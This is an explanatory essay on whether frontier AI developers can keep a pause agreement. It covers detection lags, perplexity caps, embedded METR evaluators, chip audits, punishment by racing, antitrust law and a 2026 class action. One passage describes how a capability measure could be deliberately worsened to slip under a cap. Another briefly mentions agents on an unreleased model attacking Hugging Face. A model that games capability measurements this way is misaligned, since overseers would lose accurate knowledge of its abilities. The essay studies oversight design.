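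Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki, who concedes that scores are hard to compare across companies because each has its own training data and test sets. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the first scores 0.80, the second scores 1.00, because it spreads the same total uncertainty over fewer tokens. That difference of 0.20 is nearly as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved open problems.

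Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible when a company splits text into tokens the same way as OpenAI and has OpenAI's permission to use its test set. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested that companies instead report bits per byte, which divides the total uncertainty by the length of the text in bytes rather than by the number of tokens.

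A more serious problem is that perplexity reflects only pretraining. Later training that teaches a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart, although they were released almost three years apart. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

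Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this gap from 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a constant perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, while those of the best open models rose by 13.3. A perplexity cap would therefore slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the result applies to the leading closed models, and developers under a cap would presumably put more effort into methods the cap didn't cover.

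Pachocki also warns that perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task, and that nobody knows the lowest score a perfect predictor could reach. As models approach that floor, a small improvement in the score will mean a larger jump in ability, so equally spaced thresholds would allow larger and larger jumps. He expects new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but can't say which. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he proposed no first limit and no date.

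A developer could also make its score worse on purpose. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity because it gives some real text a probability of zero, yet could be as capable as any other model. An outside tester who chose the text and had access to the model might catch a trick that crude, but would probably miss it if a developer left most of its code data out of pretraining and taught the model to program afterwards.

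### What a detection lag does

With measures this poor, a developer could cheat for some time before its rivals found out. The three-firm example so far assumed that they find out after one period. If cheating goes unnoticed for *k* periods, the cheat gains 278 in each of them and then loses 208 in every later period. With a discount factor of *d*, keeping the agreement pays when

***d*^*k* ≥ 278/486 ≈ 0.57**

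| Periods before rivals notice | Stability threshold | Highest interest rate per period at which firms keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 15% |
| 12 | 0.95 | 5% |

False alarms weaken the agreement in a similar way. Suppose a test has some chance of wrongly showing cheating in each period, and the firms then go back to competition for good. This makes the agreement worth less to every firm, and the threshold becomes 0.57 divided by the chance that no false alarm occurs. A 25% chance of a false alarm raises it to 0.76, the same as letting cheating go unnoticed for two periods. A measure as uncertain as the 71-hour estimate would lead to both missed cheating and false alarms.

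However, a patient firm that discounts the future at 10% a year would keep this agreement even if cheating took almost six years to detect. This is because the gain from the quota is large and a cheater's advantage ends when the cheating is discovered, whereas a lead in AI does not.

### Hidden models and shared danger

Fudenberg and Koh add hidden models to their account of two firms that share a danger. Each model a firm builds stays secret for a fixed lag, and it earns money and creates danger only once it becomes public. Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen of its rival fits with pacing, and races otherwise. A firm that cheats can therefore race for the whole lag while its rival is still pacing. Once the rival notices, both race at full speed, and the firm that cheated keeps the lead it has built.

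Their Proposition 4 gives the conditions under which the threat of such a race is enough to sustain pacing. If the hazard is below a lower boundary (0.5 in their main example), the threat is never enough. If it is between that and an upper boundary (1.0), pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than a critical length. At or above the upper boundary, pacing can last at any lag. Joint racing remains possible in all three cases, so good detection permits pacing but does not guarantee it.

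Calculating the critical lag requires the value of cheating. With the example's parameters and a hazard that is constant above the safety threshold, the paper's formula reduces to an average of two extremes:

**value of cheating = *w* × (value if noticed at once) + (1 − *w*) × (value if never noticed)**

The weight *w* is e^(−(1.5 + hazard) × lag). It is 1 when there is no lag and shrinks towards 0 as the lag grows. Pacing is worth 0.400 whatever the hazard, since firms that pace face no danger. The numbers in the table come from this calculation, not from Fudenberg and Koh.

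| Hazard | Cheating, noticed at once | Cheating, never noticed | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

The lags are in the model's units of time, which don't translate into months, but they can be compared with each other. Raising the hazard by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, makes the tolerable lag seven times as long.

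Greater danger makes up for poor detection because it lowers a cheat's payoff even if nobody catches the cheat. While the rival paces, cheating raises the growth rate of the cheat's profit from 0.5 to 1.5. That extra 1.0 is the most that cheating can add, and a hazard of 1.0 cancels it. A hazard of 0.6 cancels only part of it, so the prospect of a race has to offset the rest, which it can do only if the race would start soon.

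Detection has to be good enough to deter the firm that worries least. If the detection lag is 0.3 and one firm puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, the first would keep to the agreement and the second would cheat. Better monitoring could keep both firms in the agreement without changing either's view of the danger, as long as both put the hazard above 0.5.

The attack on Hugging Face casts doubt on the assumption that hidden models are harmless, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. If hidden models are dangerous, a cheat takes on the danger before it earns anything, so longer lags in detection become tolerable. But hidden models also help to build their successors, as they do at Anthropic, so a cheat's lead could grow faster than Fudenberg and Koh assume.

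### Embedded evaluators

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could gain by letting an outside group such as METR track its internal progress, since a rival that expects to hear of cheating early has less reason to fear pacing. By the end of 2026, this proposal was the closest to being put into practice. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees equipment, office space and the use of its internal tools. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) compares their access to an employee's. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

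METR's separate study of Anthropic's speed shows how secrecy limits what an evaluator can tell rivals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Evidence that one AI developer is cheating may therefore also help its rivals speed up, whereas an oil producer doesn't learn how to pump more by hearing how much its neighbour pumped.

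Evaluators could get around this by publishing only a verdict, and METR did publish its main conclusions. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluators' judgment. METR depends on donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, though they give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared.

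Even full access doesn't make measurement precise or quick. METR spent about eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic and estimated an acceleration of between 1.3 and 3 times. The change had begun about a year earlier. Anthropic had promised no limit and was hiding nothing from METR, so this was not a failure to catch cheating. But if a developer agreed to hold its speed constant and then went 20% faster, the increase would be below the bottom of that range, and evaluators might take a long time to be sure of it.

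### Chip counts and data-centre audits

Training runs leave physical traces that capability doesn't. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write that outsiders can probably see much of frontier development because it takes many thousands of advanced chips. They add that this could change. The longer a pause lasts, the more likely this change becomes, because better chips and algorithms reduce the amount of hardware a forbidden run needs.

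Inspectors could know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to find out. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. They would use a register of chip sales to work out how many chips they should expect to find.

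A chip count without such checks would miss a great deal. Based on estimates of Anthropic's computing bill in Tom's Hardware, the company could have raised its spending on research and internal use by about 10% in the first half of 2026 without adding any chips, by moving a quarter of the capacity that served customers to those uses. Customers might have noticed slower service, but Anthropic's existing capacity shortage could have explained it.

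In May 2025, Barnett and Scher listed two open questions about a halt: which computing resources inspectors would need to monitor, and how governments could check that known chips were not being used to break it. Both were probably still open in July 2026, when the employees' petition asked for help developing tools for this monitoring. The external auditors promised under the White House accord will not settle them, because the signatories have not agreed on any limit on chips or training runs that an auditor could check.

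## Punishing a cheat when capability accumulates

If evaluators find that a developer has broken a limit on capability, the other developers need a response that makes the breach unprofitable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's November call for shared thresholds leaves open how anyone would enforce them.

Oil producers can punish a cheat temporarily. In March 2020 Russia refused to cut output, and Saudi Arabia flooded the market. Five weeks later, as the pandemic cut demand sharply, OPEC+ agreed on the largest cut in its history. A producer that pumps above its quota earns more that month but has less oil left in the ground, so it is no stronger when the dispute ends.

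In the three-firm example, a short price war is enough to deter cheating. A firm that breaks the quota gains 278 in that period and loses 208 in each period of open competition that follows. With a discount factor of 0.9, two periods of competition cost it 356 in present value, more than it gained. The firms can then return to the quota on the old terms.

A developer that has secretly improved its models still has the improvement when the agreement resumes. Suppose the improvement brings it a fixed extra income in every later period, whether the firms are competing or cooperating. The punishment then has to offset that income as well.

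| Extra income the cheat keeps, per period | Periods of open competition needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 50 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 150 | 20 |
| 178 or more | No number is enough |

The honest firms also lose 208 in every period of competition, so they would be tempted to cut a ten-period punishment short. A firm that expects this is less deterred from cheating.

How long the lead lasts matters as much as its size. If the extra 100 halved every period as rivals caught up, three periods of competition would be enough punishment instead of ten. Leads among the top developers have lasted weeks or months so far, so a punishment could still work today. It would stop working if having a lead helped a developer extend it.

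Restoring the agreement is also harder. A developer can delete a forbidden model, but its staff still know how they built it. The others must either accept its lead or catch up while it waits, and catching up increases the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, safety needs a month's pause to catch up after each month of racing. After about 1.3 units of time, two evenly matched racers do better by continuing to race than by pausing. A cartel's members can end a price war whenever they choose, but these firms have only a limited time to stop racing.

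### Racing as the punishment

If one developer breaks a pause, the natural response is for the others to resume work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 3 gives the conditions under which this threat is enough to sustain the pause. In their model, two firms start with equal capability, exactly on the safety threshold, and each sees the other's progress immediately. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever after any departure. Pacing can then last if and only if, at every capability level the firms will reach, it is worth at least as much to each firm as joint racing.

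The rule doesn't depend on the discount factor because a cheat gets no period of undetected profit. Its rival starts racing at the same moment, so the cheat is choosing between joint pacing and joint racing. Joint racing is also the worst equilibrium outcome for either firm in the model, so if the threat of it doesn't sustain pacing, no milder threat will.

With the example's parameters, the proposition requires the hazard to be at most 1.0. Suppose it is 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the safety threshold. Pacing is then worth 0.400 and racing 0.345, so the threat of racing is strong enough to deter cheating if the firms would carry it out. A punisher that ends up one unit of capability lower than it could have been loses 2 in the logarithm of its profit. In return, it avoids at most two units of time exposed to the hazard, because a racing firm takes that long to move one unit further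 above the threshold. That saves 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, less than the 2 it would lose, so the punisher races.

At a hazard of 1.2, the possible saving is 2.4, and a firm may do better by slowing down than by punishing. But a hazard that high sustains pacing without the threat of punishment.

This handover depends on the danger coming only from the most advanced system, because then a punisher that catches up with a cheat adds no danger. The three-firm example gives a different result if each racing firm adds its own risk of wiping out everyone's earnings. The table shows one period's earnings, first when one firm considers racing while both rivals hold back, and then when one of those rivals considers racing in reply.

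| Risk added by each racing firm | Cheat: hold back / race | Rival: hold back / race in reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 833 / 938 | 625 / 675 |
| 18% | 833 / 854 | 569 / 560 |
| 25% | 833 / 781 | 521 / 469 |

At a 10% risk, a firm gains by cheating and its rivals gain by punishing it. At 25%, neither cheating nor punishment is worthwhile. At 18%, the firm still gains by cheating, but its rivals do better not to retaliate, since retaliation would mostly add to the danger they already face. Cheating goes unpunished here when the risk is between about 17% and 20%. That range could be wider among real developers because they disagree about the risk. A firm that thinks the risk is low could cheat while rivals that think it is high decide against racing.

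Some punishments don't require the punisher to build anything dangerous. Barnett and Scher describe how countries could keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They think this is stable only if each country can monitor the others' projects and is able to sabotage them, and they rate the risk of war as high. Companies can't lawfully sabotage each other's projects.

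### A response window that shrinks

Even a credible punishment fails if it comes too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) estimates the time available to punish a cheat and finds that it shrinks during a pause. The paper models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. It is partly a test of Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

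The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to pick up as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

Both countries stop capability research during an agreed pause, but they keep adding chips. As in Gan's model of the contest, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause therefore covers the same distance faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

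The *response window* is the time the leader has to act before the follower catches up. Gan counts it from the day the cheating starts and subtracts any time the leader needs to restart. Inspectors have to find the cheating within that window. If they do, the leader resumes development and both countries end up racing.

Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If timely discovery leads to a race, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from keeping the pause. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, which might alarm a government even though its rival would not gain by cheating.

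A shorter window requires more intensive inspections to reach a 32% chance of discovery, and the countries pay for them out of the 1.5 that each gains from cooperating. At Gan's assumed cost, the most intensive inspections they will pay for reach 32% over 6.89 months, the *critical window*. A pause can't last once the follower can catch up faster than that.

| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up | Value of the pause after inspection costs (a race is worth 1.0) |
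|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay them. Changing one assumption at a time changes that date considerably.

| Change | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
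| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In Gan's simulations, it cuts the risk of disaster during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. The same cut to the game's 10% risk under cooperation raises the value of the pause to 2.6 and lowers the critical window to 5.44 months.

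None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence, and he took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the AI Futures Project's scenario. He also assumes that a country loses its strategic position the moment its rival passes the frozen frontier. But in his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full 36 months still finishes second, because the leader restarts with far more computing power. The dates therefore matter only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a cyberattack. The result that the window shrinks is more robust, since it requires only that computing power grows while models stay frozen.

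Gan also runs the game with the scenario's own, much higher risks, which give a race from the start of the pause an 80% chance of disaster. The leader would then rather let the follower go ahead than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, the pause can hold only from then until month 10.4. The gap between temptation and punishment appears again, this time at the start of an agreement, when its members would most need it to hold.

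The leading American developers are much more evenly matched than Gan's two countries. For rivals equal in capability and computing power, he finds that a pause can hold until month 12.4 if a cheat needs a 12-month lead to win decisively. If a six-month lead is enough, the pause can't start. Companies would therefore need cheaper monitoring than the countries in the main example, or a shorter pause.

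### Developers outside the agreement

Even if no member cheats, developers outside the agreement may keep advancing their models. A pause wouldn't give them the high prices that a cartel gives outside producers, but it would give them time to catch up. Their competition is already keeping prices down. According to The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, competition from Chinese models led Anthropic to drop a planned price rise for Sonnet 5.

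Outsiders catch up partly by learning from the leaders, through published methods and through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* recounts Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A pause would leave outsiders less to copy, whereas American shale drillers needed nothing from OPEC except the price. By Gan's numbers, the follower on its own would advance at only about 13% of the leader's full speed, and a leader that put 0.86% of its computing power into capability research, instead of 50%, would stay ahead.

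Staying ahead doesn't remove the danger from the outsider, however. Gan calculates the chance that each country's AI causes a global catastrophe when the leader slows and the follower races. In the two slower cases, the leader also uses 25% of its computing power for safety research.

| Leader's share for capability research | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
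| 50% (full speed) | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| 5% | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| 0.85% | 4% | 64% | 67% |

The parts don't always add up to the totals because of rounding. Slowing to 5% halves the total, but slowing further raises it again because the follower has longer to build dangerous systems. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the totals are 99%, 86% and 67%, so slowing further helps, but the risk stays very high. An outsider weakens a short pause much less. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and then restarts, the risk is 29%, against 27% if both pause. A 24-month pause by both would cut it to 7%, but the leader can't match that alone without letting the follower overtake it.

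Open models make the problem harder to reverse. An oil cartel can reduce a newcomer's output by offering it a quota, as OPEC did with Russia. A developer that publishes a model can't recall the copies, even if it joins the agreement the next day. Barnett and Scher expect open releases of highly capable models by default and warn that these would greatly increase the risk of deliberate harm, for example with biological weapons.

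Chinese developers, who make most of the strongest open models, have shown little interest in joining. In September, The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* quoted a China Daily editorial that compared the American proposal to a club whose rules were written "before the guest list is announced". Chinese companies released 16 models that month. American companies, including those whose heads had endorsed pacing, launched or updated at least 10 to 12, by the count in NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. Those releases would have given outsiders little reason to think that the members had begun to slow.

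A narrower agreement may be possible. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", but accepted restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which reports his remarks, adds that the status of the AI dialogue announced by the two governments in September was unclear.

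If China does not join a slowdown, its length depends on the American lead. Amodei concedes this, according to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), but would like an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, gives estimates that Chinese models were three to six months behind in September, and perhaps as much as nine once tighter controls on chips and distillation take effect. If catching up takes twice as long as the lead, as in Gan's example, the United States would have six to 18 months. Only the upper end of that range reaches Amodei's goal.

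Better security would lengthen the catch-up somewhat. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens it from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. But the extra time might not make a slowdown more likely. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She argues that fear of losing to China makes every lead feel too small. If she is right, the United States would use each extra month to get further ahead.

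### Pauses that end on a known date

Most proposed limits on AI development are temporary, because a permanent limit would give up the benefits of the technology, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes. In theory, a fixed end date can make an agreement fail from the start. If the three firms know that their quota expires after period 10, each will break it in period 10, when there is no future cooperation left to lose. Since all three expect this, none has a reason to keep the quota in period 9 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

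An uncertain end does much less damage. By the calculation in section 3, the three firms can keep a quota that has up to about a 37% chance of ending each period. People also cooperate for longer than the theory predicts. When Selten and Stoecker had students play a prisoner's dilemma over ten periods in a 1986 experiment, most learned to cooperate until near the end, but with practice they started cheating earlier.

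Shared danger can stop the unravelling altogether. In the assurance game of section 4, a firm does better by holding back if its rivals do, even in the last period, so it needs no future reward for keeping its word. One firm that doubts the danger is enough to prevent this, because it will race in the last period and the others will expect it to.

When a pause ends, AI developers start racing again. Three years of chip purchases would multiply research capacity by eight at Gan's assumed rate, so a small secret head start would matter more at the restart than it did before the pause. The threat against cheating is also weakest then, because the punishment is to resume development, which everyone is about to do anyway. After month 31.8 of Gan's 36-month pause, however, the follower no longer has time to reach the leader's frozen frontier by cheating. It could still narrow the gap, which might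 be enough for a company a few weeks behind.

Amodei's proposed waiting period has no single end date because it restarts with each much more capable model. A developer that cheats on one wait can expect its rivals to ignore the next. A series of short delays may therefore be more stable than one long pause with a fixed end date, if rivals can discover the cheating before the next model arrives.

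## Antitrust law, suspected motives and outside enforcement

Rivals who punish a cheat themselves usually have to do it by racing. Members of an ordinary cartel have to punish cheats themselves because most large economies outlaw private agreements among competitors to limit output, so no court will make a member compensate the others for selling too much. They also have to keep the agreement secret, which means each member has information it can trade for leniency. In the United States and the European Union, the first company to report a cartel can usually avoid prosecution or a fine, as Daimler did in the AdBlue case.

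OPEC can operate openly because its members are governments. When an American machinists' union sued it for price-fixing in 1978, the federal courts dismissed the case. But OPEC can't take a member such as Iraq to court for pumping too much.

A safety agreement among AI developers could be public and open to auditors, and a legislature could write it into law and fine anyone who broke it. Unlike a price war or a race, a fine hurts only the firm that cheated, and it can be as large as the offence requires. Suppose a regulator in the three-firm example discovers every breach after one period, fines the cheat and keeps the agreement going. The last column shows the fine that removes the gain from cheating when the discount factor is 0.9.

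| Extra income the cheat keeps, per period | Periods of open competition needed to deter it | Fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 309 |
| 50 | 5 | 809 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,309 |
| 178 | No number is enough | 2,089 |

The largest fine equals two and a half periods of quota profit. If the regulator catches only half the firms that cheat, every fine has to double. A firm that expects to win the whole market, worth 25,000, might not be deterred by any fine it could pay, so the regulator would also need the power to stop it from using the forbidden model.

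A law also binds companies that would never have signed an agreement. In section 4, one firm that put the chance of disaster at 5% raced, and the other two then raced as well. That firm gains about 156 by racing if the others hold back, and less if they race too. If it were sure to be fined 160 for racing, it would hold back, and the other two would then have no reason to race.

This assumes that courts don't treat the agreement as a cartel. If they do, the law penalises the firms that hold back. American buyers who win an antitrust case can collect three times what they were overcharged. Under the quota, buyers are overcharged 25 on each of 50 units, so the three firms would owe them 3,750 for every period, or 1,250 each. The quota raises each firm's profit by 208, so a 17% chance of having to pay would cancel the gain.

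An agreement to limit capability earns its members less profit than a commodity cartel does, so legal risk can destabilize it more easily. The firms in Section 2 earn 725 by holding back and 825 by cheating, with a stability threshold of 0.50. If membership adds an expected legal cost of 50 a period for each firm, the threshold rises to 0.67, and at 100 a period it reaches 1.

### How American courts treat limits on output

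Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Judges assess most agreements among competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, meaning that once a plaintiff proves the agreement exists, the court doesn't hear the reasons for it. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that limits on output are a standard example. The paper quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output limits this way because they are so likely to harm competition.

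The NCAA case also contains an exception to the *per se* rule. American colleges had limited how many of their football games could be televised. The Court weighed their reasons because a sports league can't exist unless its competing teams agree on some things, but it still struck down the limits. AI developers who wanted a court to weigh their reasons would have to argue that rivals can't supply frontier AI safely without some agreement.

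Even if a court heard the safety argument for an agreement to restrain AI capability, it might reject it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended an ethics rule that stopped engineers from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. It added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. On this view, Congress has already decided that competition is good, and anyone who thinks an industry is too dangerous for it has to persuade Congress.

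The developers could reply that preventing a catastrophe protects output. In the three-firm example, 75 units in every period have a present value of 750 units at a discount factor of 0.9. If racing creates a 1% chance per period of a disaster that closes the market for good, the present value falls to 688 units. Racing would then have to make each unit about 9% more valuable to leave buyers as well off.

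The case for AI restraint differs from the engineers' defence because a careful AI developer can be ruined by a careless rival. An engineer who refuses to cut corners may lose contracts, but the bridge still stands whatever other engineers do. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards pauses that an outside test triggers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything. But the company's lawyers have to decide before any court does, and the company would risk years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy.

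Felstead's main point is that the features a pause needs also prove to a court that the companies made an agreement, and show its terms. Those features are commitments, notice to the other companies, verification and consequences for cheating. In section 5, cutting the detection lag from four periods to one lowered the stability threshold from 0.87 to 0.57. If companies shortened the lag by sending each other regular reports on their training, a plaintiff could use the reports as evidence.

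He applies this to the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. The last column is an inference from the earlier sections.

| Version | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead | What would keep a developer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything | Its reputation |
| Formal agreement among developers | High, possibly illegal *per se* | The others' threat to resume work |
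| Separate contracts with one auditor | Lower, but one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work | The auditor's decisions |
| Law that orders a pause after a failed test | Almost none, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Government penalties |

### The class action of September 2026

The question Felstead wrote about in June reached a court on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes paid subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't need to show that a price went up, since buyers also lose if they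 pay the same price for a worse model than competition would have given them.

The plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with the essay. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that the plaintiffs trace its beginning to the employees' petition in July, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The petition shows a motive for agreeing, but it did not commit any company to anything.

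The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow its own work for safety, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument closely follows the engineers' case. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements among profit-making companies control its safety.

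The plaintiffs' distinction permits the least effective kind of restraint, slowing alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader should do this if it thinks its rival is at least 17% likely to follow. The plaintiffs' rule would let the leader slow, but would bar it from obtaining a promise that would make it more confident that the rival will follow.

The companies' best defence is that they agreed to nothing specific. Musk's endorsement was three words, no company named a limit, and all four went on developing models. Public statements can still cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, because its chief executive used a public call with analysts to tell his only rival the terms on which a price war could end. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. Amodei's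 essay carries less legal risk because in it he asked the government to mediate the talks or at least permit them. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law to start giving the public more confidence. He had also agreed with Amodei that the industry needs to pace the frontier, so a plaintiff could present the two remarks together as a willingness to coordinate a slowdown without permission.

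The disputes reported so far have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and take its part to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig (2026), *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton (2026), *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The case was then still a proposed class action, and the refusal doesn't settle whether the companies agreed to anything.

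### Telling a sincere proposal from a self-interested one

Both a genuine safety agreement and a disguised cartel would need to include every important rival, let members check on each other, penalise cheats and avoid antitrust liability. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan with the railways, whose owners lobbied for a rule that freight rates be published. The rule stopped individual railways from secretly offering discounts, and the magazine argues that embedded evaluators would do the same job for AI companies. Stigler's theory supports the railway half of the comparison, since openness makes collusion easier to police. But a safety agreement needs inspection just as much, so Amodei's wish for inspection is not evidence of either motive.

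The magazine also uses the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. He noted that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays pleased both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold more when legal shops were closed. Either group could have written the law. At Anthropic the same people may be in both groups, afraid of the technology and likely to profit from rules on it.

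Timing is also poor evidence of motive. The Korean news site OhmyNews, in *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, finds it suspicious that Amodei's second essay followed Google's release of Gemini 4, which some reviewers rated above Claude. But Amodei had asked the US Senate for mandatory testing and audits in 2023, when Anthropic was a much smaller company, as The American Conservative itself reports.

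David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, says Anthropic's lobbyists want the law to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. OhmyNews puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times more. Sacks argues that the lower number would catch small firms, including a start-up that merely adapts an open model of that size. He calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. If training runs double in size every six months, models at the lower threshold were at the frontier more than three years ago. Covering them would fit a wish to burden smaller rivals better than a fear of the most advanced systems. But the choice may be innocent, since the EU's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Anthropic could answer the charge by supporting a higher threshold,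 or one that rises with the frontier.

Requiring each firm to keep selling at least as much as before would be a sharper test of the firms' motives. In the three-firm example, each firm would still sell 25 units, the price would stay at 25, and the quota's gain of 208 would disappear. Firms that wanted a cartel would refuse, but firms that only wanted to stop training stronger models could accept, because they would have sold 75 units between them anyway. A price freeze would be a weaker test, because AI prices have been falling quickly and a freeze would itself benefit the sellers.

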